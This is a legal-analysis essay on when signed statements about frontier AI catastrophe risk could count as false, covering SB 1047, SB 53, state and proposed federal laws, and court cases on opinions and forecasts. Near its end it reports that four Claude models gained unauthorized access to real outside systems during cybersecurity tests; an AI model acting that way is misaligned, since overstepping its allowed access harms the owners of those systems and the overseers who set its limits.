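# When a sworn judgment about AI catastrophe risk counts as false

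## What AI laws ask developers to state, and under what penalty

An attestation is a signed statement, to an authority or to the public, that something is so. Company officers in the United States routinely sign them, most familiarly about their companies' accounts. Since 2024 lawmakers have drafted bills that would extend the practice to developers of the most capable AI models. These companies would attest to how they manage the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe and, in some versions, that this risk is acceptably low. Nobody can check a judgment about a rare disaster the way an auditor checks accounts against bank records, because a small probability is compatible with the disaster either happening or never happening. So it is unclear what would make such a statement false, or what the signer is risking.

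Existing state laws take their definitions from California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

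That definition doesn't specify a probability, so two careful engineers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a risk is material without either of them lying.

### The legal terms

A sworn statement is a statement made under oath or under penalty of perjury, so a wilful falsehood in it is a crime. A signature alone does not make a statement sworn. A lie in an unsworn document can still lead to fines, lawsuits or prosecution under another statute, but not to a charge of perjury.

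An opinion statement conveys what the speaker believes or judges, and implies that it may be wrong. "We consider the risk low" is an opinion, while "we ran the test in March" is a statement of fact. A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what the speaker left out. For example, a company tells a half-truth if it writes that two outside laboratories examined its model but omits that both advised against release.

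Scienter is the guilty state of mind that a fraud rule requires, such as knowing that the statement was false or being reckless about whether it was. A false or missing fact is material if it would have mattered to the person relying on the statement. In a safety report, a wrong result from a bioweapons test is probably material, but a wrong release date probably isn't.

### SB 1047 and the penalty of perjury

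State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. The bill never became law, but its earlier drafts would have required AI companies to make sworn statements. Its drafting history is largely one of lawmakers changing their minds about what a company can reasonably swear to.

Under early drafts of California's SB 1047, a developer could determine, before training a large model, that the model would not have dangerous capabilities, and so escape most of the bill's duties. Otherwise it had to take precautions, such as building the means to shut the model down, and certify every year that it had complied. The drafters first called the determination a "positive safety determination". The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains the amended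 text, shows that they renamed it a "limited duty exemption" in April 2024. The new name described the developer's legal status rather than a finding about the model. Claiming that status is arguably more modest, but the developer still had to make a finding about the model to claim it.

By June 5, 2024, the bill before the California Legislature required two kinds of certification under penalty of perjury. Each year, a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a certification of compliance and send it to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. A developer that claimed an exemption had to submit a certification "that specifies the basis for that determination".

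The annual certification mostly covered conduct that an officer can check, such as whether the company has a shutdown procedure. The exemption rested on a forecast. The developer had to be able to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability meant that the model could make certain harms significantly easier to cause, including mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data). The developer could make this determination before training began.

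The June text was less demanding than this suggests, because a developer could qualify by comparison. The planned model had to score lower on the relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than either a model already exempt or a smaller one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". Making that comparison is closer to measurement than to prediction. On a natural reading of the certification, the developer swore to the reasons and evidence behind its determination, not that the forecast would come true.

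### Whether founders could go to jail for honest mistakes

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a rebuttal published by Brookings, describes opponents' much harsher reading of the perjury clause. They argued that developers would have to "prove" their models were safe, which is impossible, and that any mistake in the proof could send them to prison because they had submitted their safety protocols under penalty of perjury. One critic claimed that the Frontier Model Division could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator and one of the bill's loudest opponents, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for a failure rather than a lie.

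Going by the text, the critics were wrong about honest mistakes, because perjury requires a wilful falsehood. The June draft also treated a developer that made a "good faith error" about an exemption as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the bill's ordinary duties. The draft specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", which answers the complaint about proof.

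The critics had a stronger case against the drafts before June. Those drafts required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Excluding a possibility is much harder than giving assurance, and few engineers would sign such a statement about a system they had not yet trained. Another worry would remain, at least in part, however the bill was drafted. A prosecutor who suspects a lie has to use emails and test logs to argue about what the officer believed, and a founder may reasonably fear that investigation even if a conviction is very unlikely. That is a reason to think about who signs and what they sign, but it doesn't support the claim that the bill made mistakes a crime.

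### What the final bill required instead

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that eliminated the limited duty exemption and the accompanying certification, which was a sworn forecast. In August 2024, further amendments removed the penalty of perjury from the annual statement and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

The second change, from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, altered what a developer would be vouching for. Reasonable assurance required the protocol to give grounds for thinking that a model's dangerous capabilities were absent or contained, while reasonable care required the company to behave as a careful developer would. The final bill listed four considerations for a court to weigh: the quality of the safety protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers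 of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company investigated and managed the risks. All four produce documents, so a court could rule on them without deciding how likely a catastrophe was.

What remained was an unsworn statement of compliance, which the California Legislature passed as part of the bill on August 28 and 29. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign it. The developer had to send it to the state Attorney General within 30 days of first releasing a model or putting it to real use, and every year after that for as long as the model stayed in use. Its minimum contents were unusual:

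- an assessment of the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, with the outcome of the company's own assessment of its capabilities
- an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol, even if the company followed it, might be insufficient to prevent those harms
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing that supported the statement, and contact details for any third parties the company relied on

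The second item is unusual because it required the officer to write down how the company's own safeguards might fail, whereas in most compliance statements the signer has reason to sound confident. An officer who claimed that nothing could go wrong would have had trouble meeting this requirement. The third item is the most useful to an investigator, because whether the officer read a particular test report before signing is a matter of fact. The bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, so the Attorney General could have compared the statement with those records.

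The final bill removed the oath but kept the judgment about safety that had caused the trouble. In the statement, the officer had to state compliance with the whole section, which barred the developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An officer who signed was therefore affirming, by implication, that the risk was not unreasonable.

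Penalties would have been civil. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Since the bill covered newly trained models only if that computing cost more than $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been more than $10 million. These penalties would not have applied to a false statement that led to no harm or imminent threat, but remedies such as injunctions and damages would have remained.

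The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were. That objection has little to do with signed statements, so the veto did not settle whether an officer should have to make one.

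### The three state laws

California's second attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, dropped the requirement for an officer's signature. It obliges a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under the framework. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. The developer does not have to conclude in any of these documents that the model is safe enough. It will usually state a judgment of that kind anyway, because it must summarize the "results" of its risk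 assessments, and such a result tends to be a sentence like "the model does not reach our threshold".

A separate rule bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. On its face, California's ban covers blog posts, podcast interviews and testimony to a committee as well as official filings. The word "misleading" extends it to half-truths. The rule does not mention scienter, but it exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

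That exemption was a late addition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed it among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's sales, so the fine can't be much of a deterrent. If the rule deters companies, it is probably because the Attorney General, who enforces the act, could publicly accuse them of lying, and documents would come out in the process.

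New York and Illinois copied the rule almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers file their reports with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each listed subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue under the act, which gives no private right of action to people harmed by a false safety statement. Published summaries of the law may not reflect the amendment. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, lists a threshold of 100 casualties and a $100 million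 test for computing costs for New York. The amended text has neither, and uses the same figure of 50 people as California.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It too takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor do not begin until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law-firm summary, notes that the penalties mirror New York's. The new element is an annual audit, in which an independent third party examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency rules. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results. Illinois therefore requires a personal signature, but it comes from an outsider and certifies compliance with procedures, so an auditor could truthfully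 certify that a company had fully followed a poor framework.

The ban in both states covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold and misdescribes its risks would break the law but face no fine under it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill from the one Pritzker signed, would set a broader rule. It would forbid a large frontier developer from deploying a model if doing so posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and would ban any materially misleading "statement or omission". The word "omission" matters because, under the enacted laws, a company that publishes only part of the truth risks a violation, but one that stays silent on a subject has arguably made no statement, unless the act separately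 required it to report.

The rules against false statements can be enforced only if someone outside the company learns that a statement was false. All three laws let developers redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but developers must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report violations of the act, which would include violations of the false-statement rule. The most likely source of a case is probably an engineer who knows that the published summary leaves out the worst test result.

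### The proposed federal law

The proposed *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in a text dated July 22, 2026, borrows most of the California scheme but changes the false-statement rule in three ways. The rule covers only what a developer writes in its transparency report, so it would not cover a misleading interview. The bill also drops the word "materially", so any inaccurate statement on a required subject counts, as does any "false impression". Finally, the rule applies only if the developer acted "knowingly". The bill includes a good-faith exception, but it seems unlikely to apply often, since a developer that knowingly misstates something will rarely have done so in good faith.

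The bill would require more of very large frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier's lead partner would sign each report, certifying among other things that it "is accurate and does not omit any material information". Within 14 days, the developer would have to describe what it will do about any recommended fixes. Within seven more days, the verifier would sign an opinion on whether those actions are adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that phrase as mitigation good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic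 risk, given the probability and size of both.

That opinion is the closest thing in these texts to a signed statement that a model is acceptably safe. It is unsworn and presented as a professional judgment, and the developer doesn't sign it. The verifier may not "knowingly" make a material misrepresentation or omission, and one that breaches its obligations can lose its license. But if a catastrophe follows, people can sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

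The developer has less protection. It has to send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that summarizes the verifier's findings and includes the opinion. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and for this penalty the bill requires no knowledge and offers no good-faith exception. Each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. If a court held that a falsehood continues until the company corrects it, a month's delay could cost up to $30 million. The bill also requires a verifier to report within seven days if it finds that an earlier representation by the developer is no longer accurate. The false-statement rules in the state laws contain no such duty.

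The table sets the rules side by side. "None stated" means that the text does not require proof of any particular state of mind.

| Text | Who speaks | To whom | State of mind required | Maximum penalty | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | Frontier Model Division | Wilful falsehood, for perjury | Criminal punishment for perjury | Prosecutors |
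| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | California Attorney General | None stated | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if harm or an imminent threat resulted | California Attorney General |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Anyone | None stated; good-faith exception | $1 million | California Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developer | Anyone | None stated; good-faith exception | $1 million, then $3 million (large developers only) | New York Attorney General |
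| Illinois law | Frontier developer | Anyone | None stated; good-faith exception | $1 million, then $3 million (large developers only) | Illinois Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act, transparency report | Frontier developer | The public | Knowledge; good-faith exception | $1 million per violation, counted daily | U.S. Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act, post-assessment report | Very large frontier developer | Under Secretary of Commerce | None stated | $1 million per violation, counted daily | U.S. Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
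| FRONTIER Act, verifier's report | Verifier's lead partner | Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer | Knowledge | Loss of license | No suit needed; the Under Secretary revokes |

### Nobody has to swear to it yet

No American law in force appears to require anyone to swear that an AI model poses no unreasonable risk. The three state laws don't, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't either. The perjury clause in SB 1047 came closest, but its drafters removed it before the final vote.

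A developer can also make promises that no statute requires, for instance to hire an outside auditor before the law obliges it to. Breaking such a promise does not by itself violate any of these laws. But a company that announces it has kept the promise when it hasn't has made a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and in California SB 53 would probably cover that statement whether or not anyone signed it.

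## First step: separate the facts from the opinion

Someone who swears that "the model poses no unreasonable risk" makes one claim about how likely a disaster is and another about how much danger people should accept in return for the model's benefits. A longer statement might also include the claim that the company ran certain tests. A court can check only the claim about tests against a log file, so it has to separate the claims before asking whether the statement is false.

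### Omnicare: when an honest opinion proves wrong

The main American authority on separating facts from opinion is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare was the country's largest provider of pharmacy services to nursing home residents, and it accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. Before it could sell stock to the public, the Securities Act of 1933 required it to file a disclosure document called a registration statement. In that document, Omnicare said it believed its contracts and pharmacy practices were "in compliance with applicable federal and state laws". It warned nearby that officials might come to interpret those laws differently.

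The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the stock then sued under Section 11 of the Act, which lets buyers claim damages if a registration statement contained "an untrue statement of a material fact" or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers suing under Section 11 don't have to prove scienter. The funds also disclaimed any allegation of fraud or recklessness, so nobody disputed that Omnicare had believed what it wrote. They argued that Omnicare was liable simply because what it wrote was wrong.

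The trial court dismissed the case because the funds had not alleged that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. An appeals court revived it, reasoning that an objectively false opinion could be an untrue statement of fact, whatever the speaker believed.

The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, compared "the coffee is hot" with "I think the coffee is hot". Only the first expresses certainty about the coffee. If the coffee is lukewarm, the second speaker has still told the truth about what she thought. Kagan also imagined a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper set a month earlier, the executive has made an untrue statement of fact, even if she didn't know about the new set. If she had said "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her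 statement would have been true, because she would have been admitting that she might be mistaken.

An opinion can still be untrue if the speaker doesn't hold it. In Kagan's example, an executive would face liability if she said she believed her televisions were the sharpest while knowing that they ranked second. An opinion can also contain an embedded fact, a checkable claim that supports it. The executive might say she believes her televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" that competitors can't get. If the company uses no such technology, the statement is untrue even if she is sincere. In both cases the falsehood has to be material.

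Omnicare's sentences had neither defect, so the funds lost on this point. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had left out facts that made its honest opinion misleading, a separate question that the third step covers.

It is unclear how far this holding extends to AI laws. Kagan stressed that Congress had banned untrue statements "of fact", and remarked that a ban on untrue statements "full stop" would have included opinions. The false-statement rule in California's SB 53 lacks the words "of fact", so the state's Attorney General could argue that *Omnicare* doesn't protect a developer's mistaken opinion. The coffee example is a good answer to that argument because it depends on what people ordinarily mean by "I think", not on the wording of a statute. But a California court would have to decide the question for itself.

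### Virginia Bankshares: stated reasons and beliefs

If a stated opinion is false when the speaker doesn't hold it, someone has to prove what the speaker believed. *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), an earlier Supreme Court case, explains why this is less difficult than it sounds. The directors of a Virginia bank asked minority shareholders to support a merger that would buy them out at $42 a share, and told them the board had approved it because it offered a "high" value for their shares. A jury found that the directors didn't believe this.

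The Court rejected the directors' argument that such statements were too vague to count as facts. When directors give a reason, they make a claim about why they acted and about the subject of the decision, here the value of the shares. Companies usually document their reasons for big decisions, so a plaintiff can use the records to test what the directors wrote. A decision to release an AI model leaves similar records, such as risk memos, notes of the release meeting and messages between the people who ran the tests.

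The case also established that a director who thinks he is lying but happens to be right is not liable. In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same limit to Section 11, so the executive who secretly doubts that her televisions are the sharpest on sale is not liable if they are.

This limit could matter a great deal for statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a chief scientist signs a registration statement that calls the risk from a model reasonable, but her emails show that she considers it far too high. The emails might prove that she didn't hold the opinion. Investors suing under Section 11 would also have to show that the risk really was unreasonable, and to decide that, the court would need its own view of how much risk is too much.

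### Four ways to word the same assurance

The table breaks down four sentences that a developer might sign. "Forecast" here means a claim about what the model is likely to cause.

| Wording | Checkable facts | Forecast | Value judgment or legal conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model poses no unreasonable risk" | Almost none | How likely a catastrophe is, and how bad | Whether that risk is worth accepting; a legal conclusion too, if a statute sets the standard |
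| "We believe it poses none" | That the speaker holds the belief | Same | Same |
| "We believe so because our tests found none" | The belief, the tests, their results, and that they are the reason for the belief | Same | Same |
| "We followed our protocol" | What the company did, and when | None | Only where the protocol itself calls for judgment |

Adding "we believe" gives an investigator one new fact to check, whether the speaker holds the belief, but this is harder to check when the speaker is a company. A company has no mind of its own, so if the chief executive thinks the risk is acceptable and the head of safety doesn't, it is unclear whose belief "we" refers to. A statute that requires a named officer to sign reduces this problem, because the court can then ask what that officer thought.

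The third wording exposes the signer to the most liability. If the company ran no tests, or if a test showed the model helping a novice through a key step in making a pathogen, the sentence contains a false embedded fact, and the signer's sincerity is no defence under Section 11. The word "because" also adds a claim about why the officer is confident. If the real reason was that a competitor had released a similar model without incident, the stated reason is false, as the directors' was in *Virginia Bankshares*.

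"Our tests found none" is also badly drafted, because no test has "unreasonable risk" as a possible result. Tests measure things like how many virology questions a model answers correctly, or how often it refuses a dangerous request. A careful lawyer would separate the measurement from the judgment: "the model scored below our threshold on all six tests, and we therefore believe the risk is not unreasonable." The claim about the scores is then either true or false, and readers can see where the judgment begins.

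"We followed our protocol" is mostly a statement about the past. If the protocol requires a particular test before release, the records will show whether the company ran it. But protocols often contain vaguer instructions, such as to apply safeguards "appropriate" to the risk, and whether a company followed one of these is again a matter of opinion. A company can also truthfully say it followed its protocol even if the protocol was bad.

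### What "unreasonable" asks the signer to weigh

The phrase "unreasonable risk" sounds like a measurement, as if there were a level above which risks become unreasonable. In American negligence law it is closer to a comparison. The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept an attendant on it. He wrote that the answer depended on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happened (L), and the burden of the precaution that would have prevented it (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

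B < P × L

For example, suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent a catastrophe that would do $10 billion in damage. An engineer who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 calculates an expected loss of $10 million, so going without the safeguard is unreasonable. A colleague who puts it at 1 in 100,000 calculates an expected loss of $100,000, so going without it is reasonable. Honest experts can easily differ by a factor of 100 about a disaster that has never happened. The formula shows that they disagree about the probability, but it can't settle which estimate is right.

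The loss is also open to dispute. Property damage is measured in dollars, but somebody has to decide how to count deaths, and whether a small chance of killing a million people is worse than a larger chance of killing a few. Those are value judgments that testing can't settle.

The definition in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk. It doesn't mention the burden of further precautions, which is one side of Hand's formula. Hand's formula, by contrast, counts an activity's benefits only if the precaution would sacrifice some of them, for instance by delaying a release.

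A model can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $5 billion, and a $100 million safeguard would halve the loss. The benefits outweigh the risk tenfold, so the model passes the bill's test without the safeguard. Under Hand's formula, skipping the safeguard is plainly unreasonable, because $100 million would avoid $2.5 billion in expected harm. Conversely, a nearly useless model whose developer has taken every precaution worth its cost could pass Hand's test and fail the bill's.

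An officer who signs "no unreasonable risk" without naming a standard has signed a statement with at least two meanings, and may believe it in one sense but not another. In a criminal case, that ambiguity would probably help the officer.

The FRONTIER Act also treats this weighing as something an official can get right or wrong. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's license after finding that the models it verified had failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer didn't make. So a sincere opinion that proves wrong, which *Omnicare* protects from a claim of untruth under Section 11, could still end a verifier's business. That seems sensible because a verifier's job is to be right, and it lets the regulator act on an honest mistake without having to call it a lie.

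### Whether leaving out "we believe" makes it a fact

Companies sometimes leave out "we believe" and write only that "the model poses no unreasonable risk". That sentence looks a lot like the executive's flat claim about her televisions, which was false once a competitor did better. *Omnicare* gives some support for reading it that way. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that investors distinguish "we believe X is true" from "X is true", perhaps especially in a registration statement, where they expect careful wording. A developer that leaves out the hedge has arguably chosen to sound certain, and a buyer could hold it to that.

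But the sentence is probably still an opinion. Kagan treated the flat claim about televisions as a fact because it was "determinate" and "verifiable". Anyone can look up two resolutions and compare them, but there is no similar way to check whether a risk is unreasonable. The directors in *Virginia Bankshares* also described the value as "high" without writing "we believe", and the Court still discussed their statement as one of reasons and beliefs. *Omnicare* does not settle the matter, since both disputed sentences began with "We believe".

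The answer could change if the company has defined its terms. Suppose its published framework defines a risk as unreasonable when a model scores above 60 percent on a named weapons test. The statement "the model poses no unreasonable risk" is then a factual claim about a test score, and it is false if the model scored 70 percent. Developers that replace adjectives with thresholds make their statements more useful to the public but also easier to prove false. They therefore have a reason to stay vague, and lawmakers who want checkable statements may have to require thresholds.

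Adding "we believe" to a plain fact is a bigger problem for regulators than leaving it out of a judgment. A television's resolution can be checked, yet the Court held that "I believe" turned a claim about it into an opinion. By the same logic, "we believe we followed our protocol" could be true even if the company had skipped a required test, as long as the signer didn't know. The omissions rule closes part of that gap. A regulator could close more of it by designing the form so that officers state facts without "we believe" and use the phrase only for the judgment that follows from them.

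### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophic risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings contain real statements about catastrophic risk to sort into fact and opinion. Section 11 covers only registration statements, not a company's blog posts or the safety reports it publishes with its models, though other fraud rules may cover those.

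Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is a registration statement under the 1933 Act, like Omnicare's. The company's chief executive, its senior finance officers and a majority of its directors must sign such a document, though not under oath. Anthropic revised the text several times, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated November 17. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration statement effective the next day, when the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the statement became effective, so a sentence from an earlier version would support a claim only if it was still there on November 18.

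The filing's most alarming statement is also its most guarded. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026) quotes it in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and says that sufficiently advanced AI systems could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The checkable fact is that people inside and outside Anthropic raised concerns. A single memo from a worried employee would be strong evidence for the part about the company. The statement presents catastrophe only as a concern that people have raised, so Anthropic has expressed no belief of its own that a plaintiff could call insincere.

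Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained about this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He says the filing mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice", and he thinks it plays down the danger quite a lot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more direct elsewhere. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Amodei's figure is an opinion that he either holds or doesn't, which gives an investor much more to test than the sentence about concerns does.

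A statement about weapons commits the company to more. In the October version, ABC News reports, Anthropic wrote that its strongest models "have demonstrated" abilities that could be of "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that later models "are expected to" show them too. "Have demonstrated" is a claim about the past that test records would support or contradict. "Are expected to" introduces a forecast. "Meaningful" is a judgment of degree, but it is partly checkable if a company's safety policy sets a threshold for meaningful assistance.

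The November 2 amendment added a sentence that mixes fact and opinion more closely. Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" a definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework. The definition is of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and meeting it could trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. "May imminently meet" is a weak forecast, because it would not be proved false if nothing happened. But Anthropic also asserted that internal estimates exist and that they support the forecast. If it had no such estimates, that assertion would be false, even if AI progress then accelerated as the sentence suggested it might.

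Some of the filing's sentences are pure value judgments. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes one of them: "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment." No event could make that false. A plaintiff would have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it, and would then struggle to explain why an investor had relied on it.

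These sentences all come from a document meant to warn investors, so none of them assures anyone that the risk is acceptable. The filing may come closest to an assurance in its account of four Claude models that gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) paraphrases Anthropic as saying that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is a real example of a claim like "our tests found none". It would be false if Anthropic's investigators had found such evidence, but it would still be true if they had missed evidence that existed.

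## Second step: ask whether an uncertain estimate can be false at all

After a court separates out the checkable facts, it still has to deal with the forecast. Suppose an officer signs a statement that her company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year, and another expert puts the chance at 1 in 100. They can't both have the right number, but it isn't obvious that either has said anything false. *Omnicare* protects a sincere opinion from being treated as untrue in one kind of securities filing. Other laws punish "false" statements without limiting the word to facts, and federal appeals courts disagree about what "false" means when someone has certified a professional judgment.

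Most of the disagreement comes from medicine. Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays for many treatments only if a doctor certifies that the patient needs them. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money is liable for three times the government's loss. A private person, often a former employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The plaintiff must prove that the statement was false, that the defendant acted knowingly (scienter), and that the statement was material and caused the government to pay.

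The act would cover an AI attestation only if a developer made it to get government money. But a doctor who certifies how long a patient will live is signing a forecast, so the cases about those certifications are probably the closest American courts have come to testing a signed risk estimate.

### The AseraCare trial

Medicare pays for hospice care, which comforts dying patients instead of trying to cure them, if doctors certify that the patient is terminally ill, meaning that in their "clinical judgment" the patient has six months or less to live. The file must also contain documents that support the prognosis. A patient who lives longer can stay in hospice as long as a doctor keeps renewing the certification.

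*United States v. AseraCare, Inc.* (Carnes, 2019) began when three former employees accused AseraCare, which ran about 60 hospices in 19 states, of billing Medicare for patients who weren't dying. The government joined the case and identified about 2,180 patients for whom AseraCare had billed at least 365 days in a row. It focused on a sample of 223. Its expert, Dr. Solomon Liao, read their records and concluded that 123 had been ineligible. The government planned to extrapolate his findings to the rest.

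A patient who has spent a year in hospice has outlived the first six-month forecast, so the government had picked its cases from among the forecasts that turned out wrong. Even a hospice with excellent doctors would have some patients like this.

AseraCare asked for a trial in two phases, and the judge agreed over the government's strong objection. The jury would first decide only whether the certifications were false, and would hear later about what the company knew. The first phase lasted about eight weeks and was mostly a dispute between doctors. Liao compared the records with published lists of symptoms. AseraCare's experts considered the same lists but judged each patient's condition as a whole. The two sides disagreed, for example, about Elsin K., who was in hospice for more than a year and eventually died in an AseraCare facility. Liao thought she was chronically ill but "overall rather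 stable, if not improving". Dr. Gail Cooney, testifying for the company, thought the same records showed a steady decline.

Liao's candid testimony hurt the government. He never testified that no reasonable doctor could have disagreed with him, and he wouldn't say that AseraCare's expert was wrong. He had also changed his mind about some patients between 2010 and 2013, and insisted that both his old and new opinions were accurate to a reasonable degree of certainty. The jury still found false claims for 104 of the 123 patients.

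The judge then decided that she had instructed the jury wrongly, because a difference of opinion between doctors is not enough to prove falsity. She ordered a new trial, but then ended the case in AseraCare's favor because she found no admissible evidence of falsity except Liao's opinion.

### What would have made a prognosis false

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, agreed with her about the law. Judge Julie Carnes wrote that a "properly formed and sincerely held clinical judgment is not untrue" just because another doctor later disputes it. The plaintiff has to show an "objective falsehood".

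That phrase is easy to misread. A statement is objectively false, in the usual sense, if it doesn't match the facts, whatever the speaker believed. It is subjectively false if the speaker didn't believe it. Carnes used "objective falsehood" for both, as long as the plaintiff could prove the flaw with verifiable facts. By her account, a certification would be false if:

- the doctor signed without reading the records, and so never exercised any judgment
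- the doctor didn't believe that the patient was dying
- the doctor relied on information that he knew, or had reason to know, was incorrect
- no reasonable doctor could have reached that conclusion from the records

Only the last of these concerns the quality of the forecast itself. Applied to AI, it means that a rival expert who testifies "I would have said 1 in 100" has not shown that the officer's 1 in 10,000 was false, but testimony that nobody competent could have got 1 in 10,000 from those test results might win the case.

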